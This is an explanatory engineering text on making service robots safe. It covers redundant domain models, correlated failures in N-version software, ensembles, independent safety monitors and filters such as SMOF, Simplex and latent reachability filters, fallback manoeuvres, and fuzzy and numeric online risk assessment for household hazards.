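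The second model prevents a failure only if the robot detects the problem in time and the model then succeeds. If the robot detects the problem in time in a share *c* of failures, and the second model succeeds in a share *s* of those, failures fall by *c* × *s*. A 41% reduction could mean that the robot detected 41% of its failures in time and the second model always succeeded, or that the robot detected 82% in time and the second model succeeded in half of them. Engineers would need to know which, because a better plan analyser helps in the first case and a better second model in the other.

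As for time, *Fault tolerant planning* reports no significant impact on performance, which is plausible because the second planner does nothing until FTplan calls on it. When that happens, the robot may have to wait for the timer to run out and then for a whole new search, and robots generally suspend their other activities meanwhile. A rover among rocks can wait, but Crestani, Godary-Dejean and Lapierre (2015), in *Enhancing Fault Tolerance of Autonomous Mobile Robots*, consider replanning too slow for surroundings that demand quick reactions. They instead provide alternatives at a lower level, giving an office delivery robot more than one way to control the same action. Even that would hardly be fast enough if a toddler ran in front of the robot, so such emergencies call for simpler reflexes or a separate safety monitor.

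### Older uses of the idea

Powell and colleagues trace the idea of checking one calculation with a different one back to Charles Babbage's mechanical computers in the 19th century. Computer scientists developed it into two main methods in the 1970s. One of them, the recovery block, combines several programs for the same job with an acceptance test. If the first program's result fails the test, the next program runs, and so on until a result passes or no programs are left. FTplan is essentially a recovery block for plans.

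The other method, N-version programming, runs all the programs and takes a vote. With three versions, two correct ones outvote a faulty one, and nobody has to write an acceptance test. But voting works only if correct programs give the same or nearly the same answer, so the Toulouse team ruled it out for plans.

Aircraft controls come much closer to meeting that requirement. Each flight control computer in the Airbus A320 runs two different programs on the same inputs. If their results diverge, the computer disconnects its own output and another computer takes over. The four computers that control pitch are of two types, with different processors and manufacturers, so they run four different pitch programs in all. At Rome's Termini station, three computers control the rail traffic, using software written by separate teams in different languages. If one computer's output differs from that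 of the other two, a hardware device cuts that computer off.

All this is expensive, though less so than the number of versions suggests. In one real system, diversity raised the cost of development, from functional specification to system test, by 42% to 71%. For a household robot, the expense would continue after the sale because someone would have to add every new appliance to both models.

### Why separately written programs fail together

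Two motors usually wear out at different times, so a spare motor makes a machine much more reliable. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* warns that this reasoning does not automatically apply to software. Programs fail because somebody misunderstood or forgot something, not because they wear out, and two people may well make the same mistake.

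In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions from the same requirements. Jack Ganssle, who writes about embedded software, recounts that each version went through a million automated tests. The versions were very reliable individually, but Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, report that several failed on the same input substantially more often than independence would predict. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence at the 99% confidence level for this problem.

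A small calculation shows how this can happen without any copying. Suppose each version fails on 1% of cases. If the failures are independent, two versions fail together on 1% of 1%, or 0.01% of cases. Now suppose that 98% of cases are easy and no version fails on them, while each version independently fails on half of the hard 2%. Each version still fails on 1% of all cases, but two now fail together on a quarter of the hard ones, or 0.5% of all cases, which is 50 times as often as before.

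| | One version fails | Two versions both fail | At least two of three fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures are independent | 1% | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| 2% of cases are hard, and each version fails on half of them | 1% | 0.5% | 1% |
| The same cases defeat every version | 1% | 1% | 1% |

In the middle row, a two-out-of-three vote is no better than a single program. A recovery block with two programs and a perfect acceptance test would still halve the failures, because it needs only one correct program rather than a majority.

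The general rule takes one line. Let θ be the probability that a separately written version fails on a given case. Averaged over all cases, one version fails with probability E[θ], and two fail together with probability

E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

The term E[θ]² is the probability that two programs fail together if their failures are independent. The variance, Var(θ), measures how much the difficulty differs from case to case, and it is never negative. In the example, E[θ]² is 0.0001 and Var(θ) is 0.0049. So if some cases are harder than others, even teams that never speak to each other will produce programs that fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

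This holds for teams that work in much the same way. If they use different methods, what is hard for one may be easy for the other. The covariance between the two difficulties then replaces the variance, and it can be small or even negative. This makes the case for having the rover's second model use named places instead of coordinates stronger than the case for simply hiring a second team.

Knight and Leveson's result annoyed supporters of N-version programming. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the two researchers complained that critics had misrepresented their work, and pointed out that they had examined only one hypothesis, that versions fail independently. Rejecting it means that nobody can multiply the versions' failure rates to estimate how often they fail together, but using several versions can still help. Powell and colleagues cite a later analysis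 of the same data, which found that voting made the system substantially more reliable than a single version.

That matters most where the rates are very low. Suppose two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, both would fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. By the rule of three, checking this directly would take 30 billion hours without a joint failure, whereas checking each program's own rate would take 300,000 hours without a failure. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such low rates, and that the arguments for assuming it without experiments are too weak.

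In the rover experiment, the team put faults into only one of the two models. This is a sensible way to test whether the switch works, but it provides little evidence about the joint failures that Knight and Leveson worried about. The fourth world, where plans were hard to find even without injected faults, may be a mild example of joint failure, and including that world reduced the benefit.

Cost used to limit how many versions of a program people could write. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) observes that large language models have made programs so cheap that people are again experimenting with many versions of one specification. A second domain model for a household robot might now take an afternoon to write. But if the same language model writes both, they may be more like two attempts by one programmer than the work of two programmers, and a person would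 still have to check that they differ.

### Two models and a hot stove

A second model could keep the robot from putting a plastic bowl on a hot stove, even if nobody thought about heat when writing either model. Suppose the first model lists flat surfaces by their coordinates and includes the stove top. The second refers to places by name and allows dishes only on the counter, the table and the draining board. Because the person who wrote it happened to leave out the stove, a robot planning with the second model would never put the bowl there.

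Two models written differently have different gaps, so a situation that neither author foresaw may be missing from only one of them. This gives a second model an advantage over a hazard list, which covers only the dangers someone has named.

But the robot would never use the second model. FTplan switches models after a failure to plan, to act or to reach a goal. Here the planner finds a plan before the timer runs out, the arm sets the bowl down without trouble, and the goal check passes if the stove top is listed as a place for dishes. Only a plan analyser could catch the mistake, and only if someone had written a rule about heat or stoves.

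According to Powell and colleagues, recovery blocks fail mainly because of related faults, either between the programs or between a program and its acceptance test. The stove is an example of a fault shared with the test, because the planner's developers and the goal checker's developers had the same idea of what counts as tidying up.

Running both planners in parallel wouldn't necessarily help. The second planner would propose the counter, but FTplan couldn't treat the difference as a warning, since good plans often differ. A designer could instead require every plan to be valid under both models. This check would rule out the stove, but also every harmless place the second model's author had forgotten, such as the windowsill. The robot would be safer but would ask for help more often.

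The second model won't help the robot handle a heat hazard if both models lack the concept of heat. Two authors will probably leave the same gap if they work from the same hazard list or have both thought only about collisions. A fire inspector would therefore make a better second author than another robotics engineer who uses a different notation.

A reserve model is therefore most useful when the robot gets stuck, which was the case in many of the problems in the long deployments. If a care robot's first model cannot deal with a wheelchair parked across a doorway, the robot may find a route with the second, so staff do not have to intervene. A reserve model does not help when a dangerous action looks like a success.

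### Networks trained on the same data

Engineers can build redundancy into a learning robot with an ensemble. They train several neural networks for the same task, usually from different random starting values, and combine their outputs. This takes more computing time but hardly any extra engineering, so it is much more attractive than writing a second model by hand.

It is also a weaker form of diversity, because networks trained on the same recordings learn from the same kitchens and the same normally working stoves. If no recording shows plastic near a hot plate, none of the networks could have learned about it, whatever their starting values. In the calculation above, θ is close to 1 for such a case, so adding networks barely lowers the probability that all of them fail.

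The 2021 paper on redundancy in the perception systems of self-driving cars, cited earlier for its calculation of accident-free kilometres, also tested whether neural networks err independently. Networks with the same recognition task made correlated errors, even when they had separate training data and architectures. Training them specifically to err independently did not solve the problem. Giving each network a different view of the object, in this case a flat projection of a three-dimensional handwritten digit, helped more, but some correlation remained. Recognising digits is very different from working in a kitchen. Still, if separate data are not enough for a task this simple, there is little reason to expect independent errors from an ensemble trained on one shared collection of household recordings.

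Larger models may worsen this problem. Many vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a spoken or written instruction into movements, start from public networks and learn from overlapping sets of robot recordings. The models in two competing companies' robots may therefore be more alike than the two rover models from one laboratory in Toulouse.

Ensembles of policies also have the problem that ruled out voting on plans. If one network steers the arm to the left of a vase and another steers it to the right, either movement is correct, but their average knocks the vase over. Some systems therefore use disagreement between the proposed actions as an alarm instead of averaging the actions. But networks that share a gap in what they learned may propose the same wrong movement, and then there is no disagreement to trigger the alarm.

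Powell and colleagues describe data diversity, a method that needs no second policy and could suit learned robots better. Some faults show up only for very particular inputs, so the same program may succeed if its input changes slightly. A robot that cannot grasp a cup can roll back ten centimetres and look again from there. Like FTplan, data diversity can begin only after a noticeable failure.

If a robot keeps learning, the policy it had before the latest round of learning can serve as a second model, so engineers don't have to build one. They could keep the last version they tested and return to it when the new one starts to fail. This would protect against errors introduced by recent learning, but not against gaps the old version also had. The old version's knowledge of the home may also be out of date.

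A different source of information is likely to help more than another network with dangers that appear in none of the recordings. For example, an infrared thermometer on the gripper might help more with the salad bowl than a fifth policy trained on the same kitchen videos, but someone would first have to think of measuring heat.

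## An independent safety monitor on a mobile manipulator

The reserve planner in Toulouse took over only after a plan had failed, so it could not protect against a dangerous action that looked like a success. A safety monitor is a separate component that watches the robot and blocks or overrides unsafe commands, whichever program issued them. It doesn't have to plan or carry out tasks, so engineers can keep it simple enough to check thoroughly.

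### A pulse and a switch

The simplest monitors check only whether the main computer is still working, as the watchdog processor on the RoboX tour guides did. *Development of Safe Autonomous Mobile Service Robots using an Active Integrated Approach* (Ertle, Voos and Söffker, 2010) describes a similar monitor for a Pioneer, a wheeled research robot. A small microcontroller board with its own batteries disconnects the drive motors if the main computer's regular pulse, or heartbeat, stops. The pulse also slows when collision avoidance takes longer to respond, so the board can react to an overload before the computer crashes.

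The software on the board could fail too, so an analogue circuit checks the pulse independently. It averages the signal and keeps the motors connected only while the average voltage stays between two limits. The robot can move only if the microcontroller and the analogue circuit both allow it. If the pulse is too fast, which indicates a loose contact, the board goes into a repair mode until someone resets it. The board also has its own sensors and switches off the drives if the robot moves erratically or starts to tip over.

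This arrangement detects when a computer has crashed, locked up or slowed down, but not when a working computer makes a bad decision. For example, the computer's pulse stays regular while the robot carries a plastic bowl to a hot stove.

### From a hazard to a rule

To stop a bad decision, a monitor needs rules about what the robot is doing. Machin, Guiochet, Waeselynck and colleagues (2018) present a method for deriving these rules in *SMOF*, short for Safety Monitoring Framework. They developed it at LAAS-CNRS, the laboratory that also built the two-model planner. According to LAAS's *Safety monitors for critical autonomous systems*, engineers had typically written such rules ad hoc, and monitors could do little more than cut the power permanently. The team tried the method on several industrial robots, including a mobile manipulator, an arm on a driving base, that the German manufacturer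 KUKA built to carry boxes around a factory among human workers.

The method begins with a hazard analysis. Engineers draw each task as a sequence of messages between the robot and the people around it. They then apply guide words such as "no", "later" and "other than" to each message and ask what would happen if it deviated in that way. *Safety MOnitoring Framework (SMOF)* (Masson, Machin and colleagues, 2016) gives an example from the KUKA robot. If the robot presents its gripper to the user later than planned, the user may no longer be paying attention, and the gripper may hit them.

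Engineers examined 1,623 deviations for another robot, which inspects runway lights at night. They found 97 that could do harm and traced these to ten hazards. The monitor could handle four of them. Five required operating rules, such as having the control tower confirm the runway, and one concerned the mechanical structure.

Each hazard assigned to the monitor becomes a rule about quantities that the monitor can measure. One rule for the KUKA robot is that the arm must be folded whenever the base drives at a set speed V₀ or faster. With v for the speed of the base, this means that at all times

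the arm is folded, or v < V₀.

The monitor has to act before the robot breaks the rule, so the engineers set a warning margin below V₀. Its width depends on how much speed the robot can gain before the brakes take effect. Suppose the base accelerates at up to 1 m/s², and the monitor and brakes together need 0.3 seconds to respond. The robot can then gain up to 0.3 m/s. If V₀ is 1 m/s, the monitor has to trigger the brakes as soon as the speed reaches 0.7 m/s.

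Three ranges of speed and two arm positions give six states:

| Speed of the base | Arm folded | Arm extended |
|---|---|---|
| Below the margin | safe | safe |
| Within the margin | warning: lock the arm | warning: brake |
| V₀ or faster | warning: lock the arm | unsafe |

A warning state is one from which the robot could become unsafe in a single step. The robot may drive fast with its arm folded, but the monitor locks the arm so that it can't extend. The monitor also locks the arm when the speed is within the margin below V₀, because the arm might extend just as the speed reaches V₀. If the arm is already extended, the monitor brakes instead.

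A monitor with only brakes could also enforce the rule, by braking within the margin whatever the arm was doing. But the robot could then never reach V₀, even with its arm folded. SMOF rejects this strategy because strategies must be permissive as well as safe. By default, permissive means that the robot can get from any state it can reach to every state that is not unsafe. Without such a requirement, SMOF would accept a monitor that never released the brakes.

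A program then searches for a strategy that meets both requirements. In each warning state, the monitor can use neither, either or both of the two interventions. That gives four options per state, so three warning states allow up to 4³ = 64 strategies. The program builds strategies one state at a time and drops any partial strategy that cannot lead to a solution. It tests the rest with a model checker, which goes through every state a model can reach. For the arm rule, only the strategy in the table passes.

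### When a rule gets in the way of the job

Another rule for the KUKA robot forbids it to tilt a gripped box too far, because parts could fall out. The monitor could stop the arm from rotating, but this would not prevent a violation if the gripper was already tilted when it closed on the box. The engineers first weakened the rule so that it did not apply in the storage area, where parts would fall only a short way. They later found they could keep the original rule if the monitor could also lock the gripper. This solution is better but requires another reliable piece of equipment.

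The monitor for the runway robot was harder to design. The robot holds a light sensor out to one side and has to pass it 15 to 20 centimetres above the lamps, while keeping well away from people. Its two laser scanners could not distinguish low obstacles from tall ones, so a monitor that stopped for every nearby obstacle would have kept the robot from measuring any lamps. The engineers had to add a third scanner and a second intervention, which prevents the robot from steering towards the lamps. Their more realistic model, with several obstacles at once, had 94 warning states and up to 4⁹⁴, or about 4 × 10⁵⁶, strategies. The program failed to find one that worked, so the team wrote a strategy by hand and used the model checker to confirm that it worked.

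Separate programs often control the arm and the base, and neither has complete information about the robot, so rules that link the arm and base are still needed. *ROSMonitoring in Action* (2026) adds an external monitor to a simulated mobile manipulator that uses standard software for driving and for moving the arm. The monitor checks movement requests against rules about the combined state of the arm and base before passing them on. Engineers can add such a monitor to an existing robot without changing its driving or arm software.

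The monitor's own parts have to work. Machin and colleagues (2014) assume that the monitor and its sensors are free of faults, and rely on redundancy and verification to ensure this. Engineers can come close to fault-free operation with a speed sensor and a switch on the arm, but the assumption is much harder to defend for a camera that has to recognise people.

### A trusted controller takes over

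SMOF's interventions are simple, such as braking or locking the arm. In a related design called Simplex, the monitor is a small decision module that instead switches between two controllers. An advanced controller, which may be a learned policy that nobody can verify, normally runs the robot. The backup is a much simpler controller that engineers have verified. *SOTER on ROS* (2020) provides this arrangement for robots that use ROS, a widely used collection of robot software. Its backup controller could, for example, steer the robot to a safe state using only reliable sensors.

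The decision module has to switch to the safe controller while that controller can still keep the robot out of harm. Let R be the set of states from which it can do so. At each check, the module must verify that the robot will still be in R at the next check, whatever the advanced controller does in between. If it can't verify this, it switches. A module that checks ten times a second can therefore let the robot get closer to danger than one that checks once a second.

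The safe controller only has to bring the robot to a safe state, which makes it much easier to verify than a second planner that has to do a whole task, such as clearing a table. The verification also remains valid when the learned policy changes, because it doesn't depend on what the policy does. Every round of learning sets the count of harm-free hours back to zero, and Simplex removes much of this problem for the harms that the decision module checks.

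### Computing whether a way out still exists

A safety filter checks each action before the robot carries it out, and replaces any that would leave the robot with no safe next action. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes such a filter for robot arms near people. The filter repeatedly computes an intended path and a failsafe path that brings the arm to a standstill. It checks every link of the arm against every part of the human body throughout the movement. The arm follows the intended path only if the filter has verified that it can still stop safely afterwards. Otherwise it follows the last failsafe path that passed the check. An arm that starts from a safe standstill therefore always has a verified way to stop.

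A more general method, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, works out from which states the robot can still avoid failure. Let ℓ(s) be a number that is negative if state s is a failure, and let f(s, a) be the state that follows when the robot takes action a in state s. The value of a state is then

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), maxₐ V(f(s, a)) }.

V(s) is the lowest value that ℓ will reach if the robot acts optimally from now on. If V(s) is negative, the robot will fail whatever it does, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

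A robot driving towards a staircase at v = 1 m/s that can brake at no more than b = 0.5 m/s² needs v²/2b = 1/(2 × 0.5) = 1 metre to stop. Let ℓ be its distance to the edge, negative beyond it. If ℓ is 1.5 metres, the robot can stop half a metre short of the edge, so V = 0.5 and the filter does nothing. If ℓ is 0.8 metres, V = −0.2 and the robot can no longer stop in time. The filter therefore has to take over before V reaches zero, and in practice engineers set the threshold somewhat above zero to allow for delays and errors.

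### A filter that learns from camera images

It is easy to write a formula for the distance to a staircase, but hard to write one for whether a bag of sweets is about to spill. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, let the robot learn both ℓ and V from images. They first train a world model, a neural network that condenses camera images into a set of numbers, called the latent state, and predicts how an action will change that state. People label images in which something has visibly gone wrong, and a classifier trained on these labels serves as ℓ. The computer then learns V by trial and error inside the world model, so the robot doesn't have to cause any more spills.

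They first tested this latent safety filter on a simulated car, for which they could compute the exact answer. They started the car from 250 positions where it could still avoid a collision, and with the filter it avoided a collision in 240 of these cases. With a learned filter that had access to the car's true position and dynamics, it did so in 246.

In a second simulation, a robot had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking them over, though it could touch and tilt them. Without a filter, the robot knocked one over in 36% of 50 runs. The filter reduced this to 20% and raised the share of successful lifts from 64% to 80%. With an alternative method at its stricter setting, the robot knocked a block over in 22% of runs and left the task unfinished in another 70%.

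The third test used a real arm and an open bag of Skittles sweets. The world model learned from 1,300 recordings: 1,000 of random movements, 150 in which the arm picked up the bag without spilling and 150 in which it spilled. The team deliberately trained a bad policy. In its demonstrations, a person lifted the bag by the closed end while the opening was sealed, so the policy never learned that lifting it this way could spill the sweets. Without the filter, it spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs, often most of the bag. With the filter, it spilled in 4 of 15, and in three of those only a single sweet fell out. A well-trained policy lost one sweet in 15 runs both with and without the filter, so the filter doesn't seem to hinder a policy that already works well.

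These results are promising, but with 4 spills in only 15 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true spill rate is about 8% to 55%.

The filter had learned only from red Skittles bags. It also prevented spills from green and purple ones, and with a black cloth on the table. But it failed with Classic and Peanut M&M's, whose bags are stiffer and more like paper. It began to intervene with the Classic bag, but too late. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the image network recognised the bags as similar, while the world model had learned only how a Skittles bag moves. This is a serious weakness for a home robot, since homes contain many things that look familiar but behave differently.

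*When World Models Lie* (2026) proposes a filter that becomes more cautious when the world model has been wrong. The filter compares the predicted latent state with the one the robot infers from its sensors. The larger the recent errors, the wider the range of states it considers, and it uses the lowest value of V in that range. This might help with the M&M's if the bag moves oddly for a moment before it spills, but the extra caution comes too late if the spill is the first thing the model predicts wrongly.

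A more cautious filter also refuses more actions that would have been safe. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) shows how to calculate the minimum number of these refusals. It groups similar latent states and actions into cells and considers a filter that makes one decision per cell. To let no recorded unsafe action through, the filter must refuse every action in any cell that contains one. If the recordings include 1,000 safe actions and 200 of them share a cell with an unsafe one, the filter must refuse at least those 200, or 20% of the safe actions.

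How often the filter refuses safe actions depends on which details the latent state preserves. Mootz and colleagues compared three designs in a visual navigation task. The design that refused the fewest safe actions and let the robot reach the most goals used a separate image network, trained only on safety labels, alongside the world model. But no network can recover what the cameras didn't record. If a hot ceramic plate looks just like a cold one, the filter has to refuse both or sometimes accept the hot one.

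Mootz and colleagues also set the filter's threshold with conformal calibration, a statistical method that limits the probability of accepting an unsafe action to a chosen level δ. The method needs at least 1/δ − 1 recorded unsafe actions that the filter did not learn from. For a limit of 1%, 99 are enough, but a limit of one in a million would require 999,999. The guarantee holds only if the unsafe actions that arise in use are of the same kind as the recorded ones, so it does not cover truly unforeseen ones.

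### Dangers that nobody specified or labelled

Monitors that judge the robot's behaviour still depend on someone identifying the dangers beforehand, whether in a hazard table, a formula or a set of labelled images. But the designers need to foresee only the harm, not its cause. For example, the arm rule applies whether the robot speeds up because of a software fault, a misunderstood instruction or a newly learned behaviour.

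The bowl on the stove is harder to cover. An analyst who applies "other than" to "put the dishes by the sink" might well think of the stove, but the monitor would have to detect that the bowl is plastic and the hotplate is hot. A neural network that recognises objects could help, but it is the kind of unverified software that the monitor is meant to guard against. Ertle and colleagues leave such dangers to the robot's planning software, where rules assign a numerical risk to each situation.

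With latent safety filters, designers collect examples of failure instead of writing many of the rules by hand. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that their filter protects only against outcomes the world model can predict, so the training data must include some unsafe behaviour. A laboratory can easily spill 150 bags of sweets, but kitchen fires are too dangerous to stage that often. The designers also have to recompute V for each new kind of failure they want to prevent.

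Gaps in the training data can make the filter too cautious rather than less safe. When Nakamura and colleagues trained the car's world model without any right turns, the filter treated positions as unsafe if only a right turn could prevent a collision. With the M&M's, the missing data concerned a danger instead of a way to avoid one, so the filter became too confident. Engineers will notice excessive caution when the robot repeatedly fails to move, but they may not notice overconfidence until something spills.

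### When stopping is dangerous

The filter for robot arms treats a standstill as safe, and the heartbeat board cuts the power to the wheels. Stopping is usually safe for a slow robot in an open room. But a robot that stops in a narrow corridor during a fire blocks the escape route, and a walking robot without power falls over. Malm and colleagues found in 2010 that in most accidents between people and robots, a person is crushed against an object. If the robot only switches off, that person stays trapped.

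*Safe-ROS* (2025), which describes an independent safety system for a robot that inspects nuclear sites, also warns that a robot may stop in a hazardous location. Ertle and colleagues themselves advise great care where switching off the motors is not enough.

The monitor becomes more complex if the robot has to choose its fallback to suit the situation, as it would any other action. In the corridor, the robot would drive on to the next open space, and if a person were pinned against a wall, it would back away. The monitor would then need to detect exits and trapped people, and driving to safety would depend on navigation, sensors and a charged battery. Engineers would have to verify all of this, although the monitor was supposed to be the part that is easy to verify.

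The runway team faced this choice because a robot standing on the runway endangers an aircraft that has to make an emergency landing. The team originally planned for the robot to drive off by itself, but gave this up because it would have had to certify everything the robot needs for the drive, including the battery charge, which the robot can't measure precisely. Instead, the robot keeps reporting its position, and the monitor stops it if the connection fails. The operator then knows where it is and can fetch it. This is sensible for an airport with an operator on duty.

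Adding fallbacks also makes the strategy harder to find and check. With two interventions, each of the 16 warning states has 4 options, which allows up to 4¹⁶, or about 4 billion, strategies. Five interventions give 32 options per state and up to 32¹⁶, or about 10²⁴, strategies.

Some designs fall between a plain stop and a monitor that can judge every situation. Arora and colleagues (2015) compute a library of emergency manoeuvres for a helicopter in advance, so the safety system only has to choose one when needed. Engineers then have to certify the part that carries out the manoeuvre, but not the whole planner. Kane and Koopman (2013) have the normal controller attempt a gentle stop first, with a separate hard stop in case that fails.

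A service robot could have a similarly short list of fallbacks, such as stopping, releasing its grip and backing up a metre along the path it has just taken. Each would have a simple condition, such as a clear view behind the robot before it backs up. The list wouldn't cover every emergency, but engineers could verify it. To leave a corridor when the fire alarm sounds, the robot would need a signal from the alarm and one more manoeuvre. If it had to work out for itself that people were trying to escape, its monitor would be about as hard to verify as the software it checks.

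## A service robot that rates risk as it acts

A safety monitor simple enough to verify cannot determine whether a bowl is plastic or a hotplate is still hot. Between 2009 and 2013, engineers at the University of Applied Sciences Ravensburg-Weingarten and the University of Duisburg-Essen, both in Germany, used a service robot's planner to assess such risks. The robot works out which situations its next steps could lead to, rates the risk of each as a number, and avoids those with high numbers. Engineers call this online, or dynamic, risk assessment.

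### Harm without touching anyone

Until then, research on robot safety had dealt mostly with collisions. Ertle analyses hazards with the hazard triangle, in which an accident needs a source of dangerous energy, a trigger, and a person or thing in harm's way. Removing any one of them prevents the accident. In a factory, the moving robot is the source, and a safety cage keeps the workers out of harm's way. In the kitchen fire, the stove is the source and the robot is only the trigger.

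Ertle sorts hazards by their source and trigger. A robot that drives into somebody is both the source and the trigger. If a user sprays a robot with the shower while it cleans the bathroom, the robot's electricity is the source and the user is the trigger. If a robot crossing guard waves people into the path of a car it has overlooked, the car is the source and the robot is the trigger.

An object interaction hazard arises when a robot, without injuring anyone by touch, brings together two objects that are dangerous in combination. For example, a robot tidying away a plugged-in hairdryer from the edge of a basin might drop it into the water while a person is washing their hands.

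In Ertle's view, a robot becomes responsible for an object when it starts to handle it. It is harder to decide when this responsibility ends. A knife is no longer a concern once it is in a closed drawer, but a candle full of hot wax is still dangerous after the robot has put it down and begun its next task.

### Degrees of risk instead of barriers

Engineers often guard against a known danger with a barrier, a rule that blocks an action or triggers a countermeasure when conditions become unsafe. Barriers divide situations into safe and unsafe, which causes trouble when several dangers occur at once. Suppose a robot carrying hot soup stands in a doorway between a toddler and a dog. If one barrier forbids it to be near the toddler and another forbids the same for the dog, every option counts as unsafe, including standing still, and the barriers give the robot no basis for choosing among them.

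Wardziński proposed a scale instead, for autonomous vehicles. The vehicle estimates where a situation falls between perfectly safe and an accident, so it can choose the least dangerous option even when none is safe. *Dynamic risk assessment in autonomous vehicles motion planning* (Wardziński, 2008) applies this to current and foreseen situations in two simulated scenarios. According to *Safety assurance strategies for autonomous vehicles* (2008), the vehicle must keep track of its surroundings and predict what could happen next. Ertle notes that Wardziński did not explain in detail how to obtain the risk values or make the predictions, and the German work aimed to supply both.

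### The wrong medicine

Voos and Ertle distinguish two kinds of risk. Physical risk comes from the robot's movement near people and things, while deliberative risk comes from its decisions. In their example, a robot has to bring somebody medicine in a yellow box. It can do serious harm by bringing the wrong box, even if it moves gently.

They considered it impractical to calculate such risks exactly. Someone asked to put a hand on a stove would assume at least a medium risk without knowing any probabilities. Voos and Ertle therefore used fuzzy logic, in which a value can belong partly to one category and partly to the next, so that a risk may be somewhat medium and somewhat large. Engineers can then write rules in words:

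- If the goal is to deliver a drug, the deliberative risk is large.
- If the goal is to deliver a drug and the robot is highly confident that it has the yellow box, the deliberative risk is small.
- If an object is close and the robot is highly confident that it is a person, the physical risk is large.

The planner uses the deliberative risk to choose what to do. The physical risk sets limits on speed and distance for the software that controls the robot's movements.

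In a first test on a wheeled robot with a light arm, the physical risk rose as the robot approached a person, and the robot slowed down. Seven seconds into the test, it received the order to deliver the medicine. At first, its confidence that the box was yellow was low, so the deliberative risk was high. As the lighting improved, its confidence grew and the deliberative risk fell.

Uncertainty about the box raises the risk rating, as it should, but uncertainty about whether a shape is a person can lower it. The third rule then applies only weakly, so a child under a blanket could get a lower risk rating than an adult in plain view. A cautious designer would add a rule for anything that might be a person.

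### Safety principles

In Ertle's dissertation, formulas replace the verbal categories. Each rule, which Ertle calls a safety principle, has two parts. The first states when the rule applies, for instance when the robot is holding something plastic and there is a strong heat source nearby. The second calculates

risk = probability of the accident × its severity.

Both factors can depend on measurements such as distance or speed. Where possible, the rules refer to attributes instead of particular objects, so one rule about plastic and heat covers salad bowls, toys and remote controls.

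The robot describes the current situation as a list of facts, including where the objects are and which one it is holding. It then calculates the situation each possible action would lead to, the situations that could follow, and so on. A separate program looks up the attributes of the objects in each situation, finds the rules that apply and adds up their risks. The planner searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest combined effort and risk, and makes a new plan when the situation changes.

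Ertle suggests running several copies of the rating program, built with different compilers, and comparing their results. This would reveal computing errors but not a missing rule.

To find the hazards, engineers make a table with the objects the robot may pick up along one side and everything in its surroundings along the other, then examine every pair. With 50 objects to pick up and 200 in the surroundings, there are 10,000 pairs, so Ertle recommends grouping similar objects.

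The engineers then need numbers. Ertle uses made-up estimates from five experts to show how they could rate the probability that a plastic bowl near a hotplate causes a house fire. If the bowl touches the plate, the average estimate is 10%. To be cautious, Ertle adds a margin that depends on how much the experts disagree:

0.1 + 3.747 × 0.05 / √5 ≈ 0.184.

Here 0.05 is the standard deviation of the five estimates, and 3.747 is the value of Student's t-distribution for five estimates and 99% confidence. At 5 centimetres the result is 0.043, and at 15 centimetres it is zero. But the margin accounts only for disagreement among the experts. At 15 centimetres all five put the probability at zero, so the margin is zero too, even if they are all wrong.

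Ertle prefers to have the robot assume that a hotplate is always hot, rather than look at the knobs or measure the temperature, because this assumption cannot fail the way a sensor can. The robot then refuses to put plastic even on a cold stove, which is reasonable because someone might turn the stove on later.

### Coffee, a power plug and a gun

In 2012, Ertle and colleagues tested the method on a small wheeled robot in an area divided into 15 by 10 fields. Each step lowered the robot's score by 0.1, and reaching the goal raised it by 2. The risk in each field also lowered the score, and the robot was not to enter a field with a risk of 0.1 or more.

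The rules gave each accident a fixed severity and a probability that fell as the distance *d*, measured in fields, increased. The last column below follows from these figures, the limit of 0.1, and the small collision risk in the first row, which the robot added near any obstacle.

| What comes near what | Severity | Probability | Closest permitted distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot and an obstacle | 0.02 | 1 − 0.25*d* | 1 field |
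| Hot liquid and a person | 0.1 | 1.2 − 0.2*d* | 2 fields |
| Plastic and extreme heat | 0.15 | 1 − 0.167*d* | 3 fields |
| Liquid and high voltage | 0.6 | 1.2 − 0.2*d* | 6 fields |
| Flammable liquid and extreme heat | 0.7 | 1.143 − 0.143*d* | 7 fields |
| Gun and a person | 1 | 1 − 0.02*d* | 46 fields |

Suppose the robot carries a bowl of hot coffee past a person. When the robot is two fields away, the probability of scalding is 1.2 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.8, so the risk is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. The collision rule adds 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01, which brings the total to 0.09, just below the limit. One field away, the two risks are 0.1 and 0.015. Their total of 0.115 is above the limit, so the robot is not allowed to go there.

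In another scene, the robot found no acceptable route for the coffee because a power plug lay nearby. According to the table, the coffee has to stay six fields away from the plug, so a plug in one of the two middle rows blocks the full width of a grid ten fields wide. The robot found a route after the objects had changed places.

No plan was safe when the robot carried a gun near a person. The risk was 0.98 at a distance of one field and still 0.64 at 18 fields, about as far apart as the two could be. A second rule allowed a robot already in a dangerous situation to take whichever action led to the lowest risk, so it drove to the corner farthest from the person. Putting the gun down would have been better, but the robot had no command for that. Ertle also warns that a robot following this rule can get stuck where every step raises the risk, even if a safe place lies beyond.

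Much of this was artificial. The objects were small boxes with printed markers on top, which an overhead camera read, so the robot did not have to recognise anything itself. It had no gripper, so the experimenter placed the objects on it. It could drive at only one speed, and it planned about once a second from people's current positions, without predicting where they would go. The risk values were also invented for the demonstration. The experiment therefore shows that the planner responds sensibly to risk values, but not that a robot can obtain good ones in a real kitchen.

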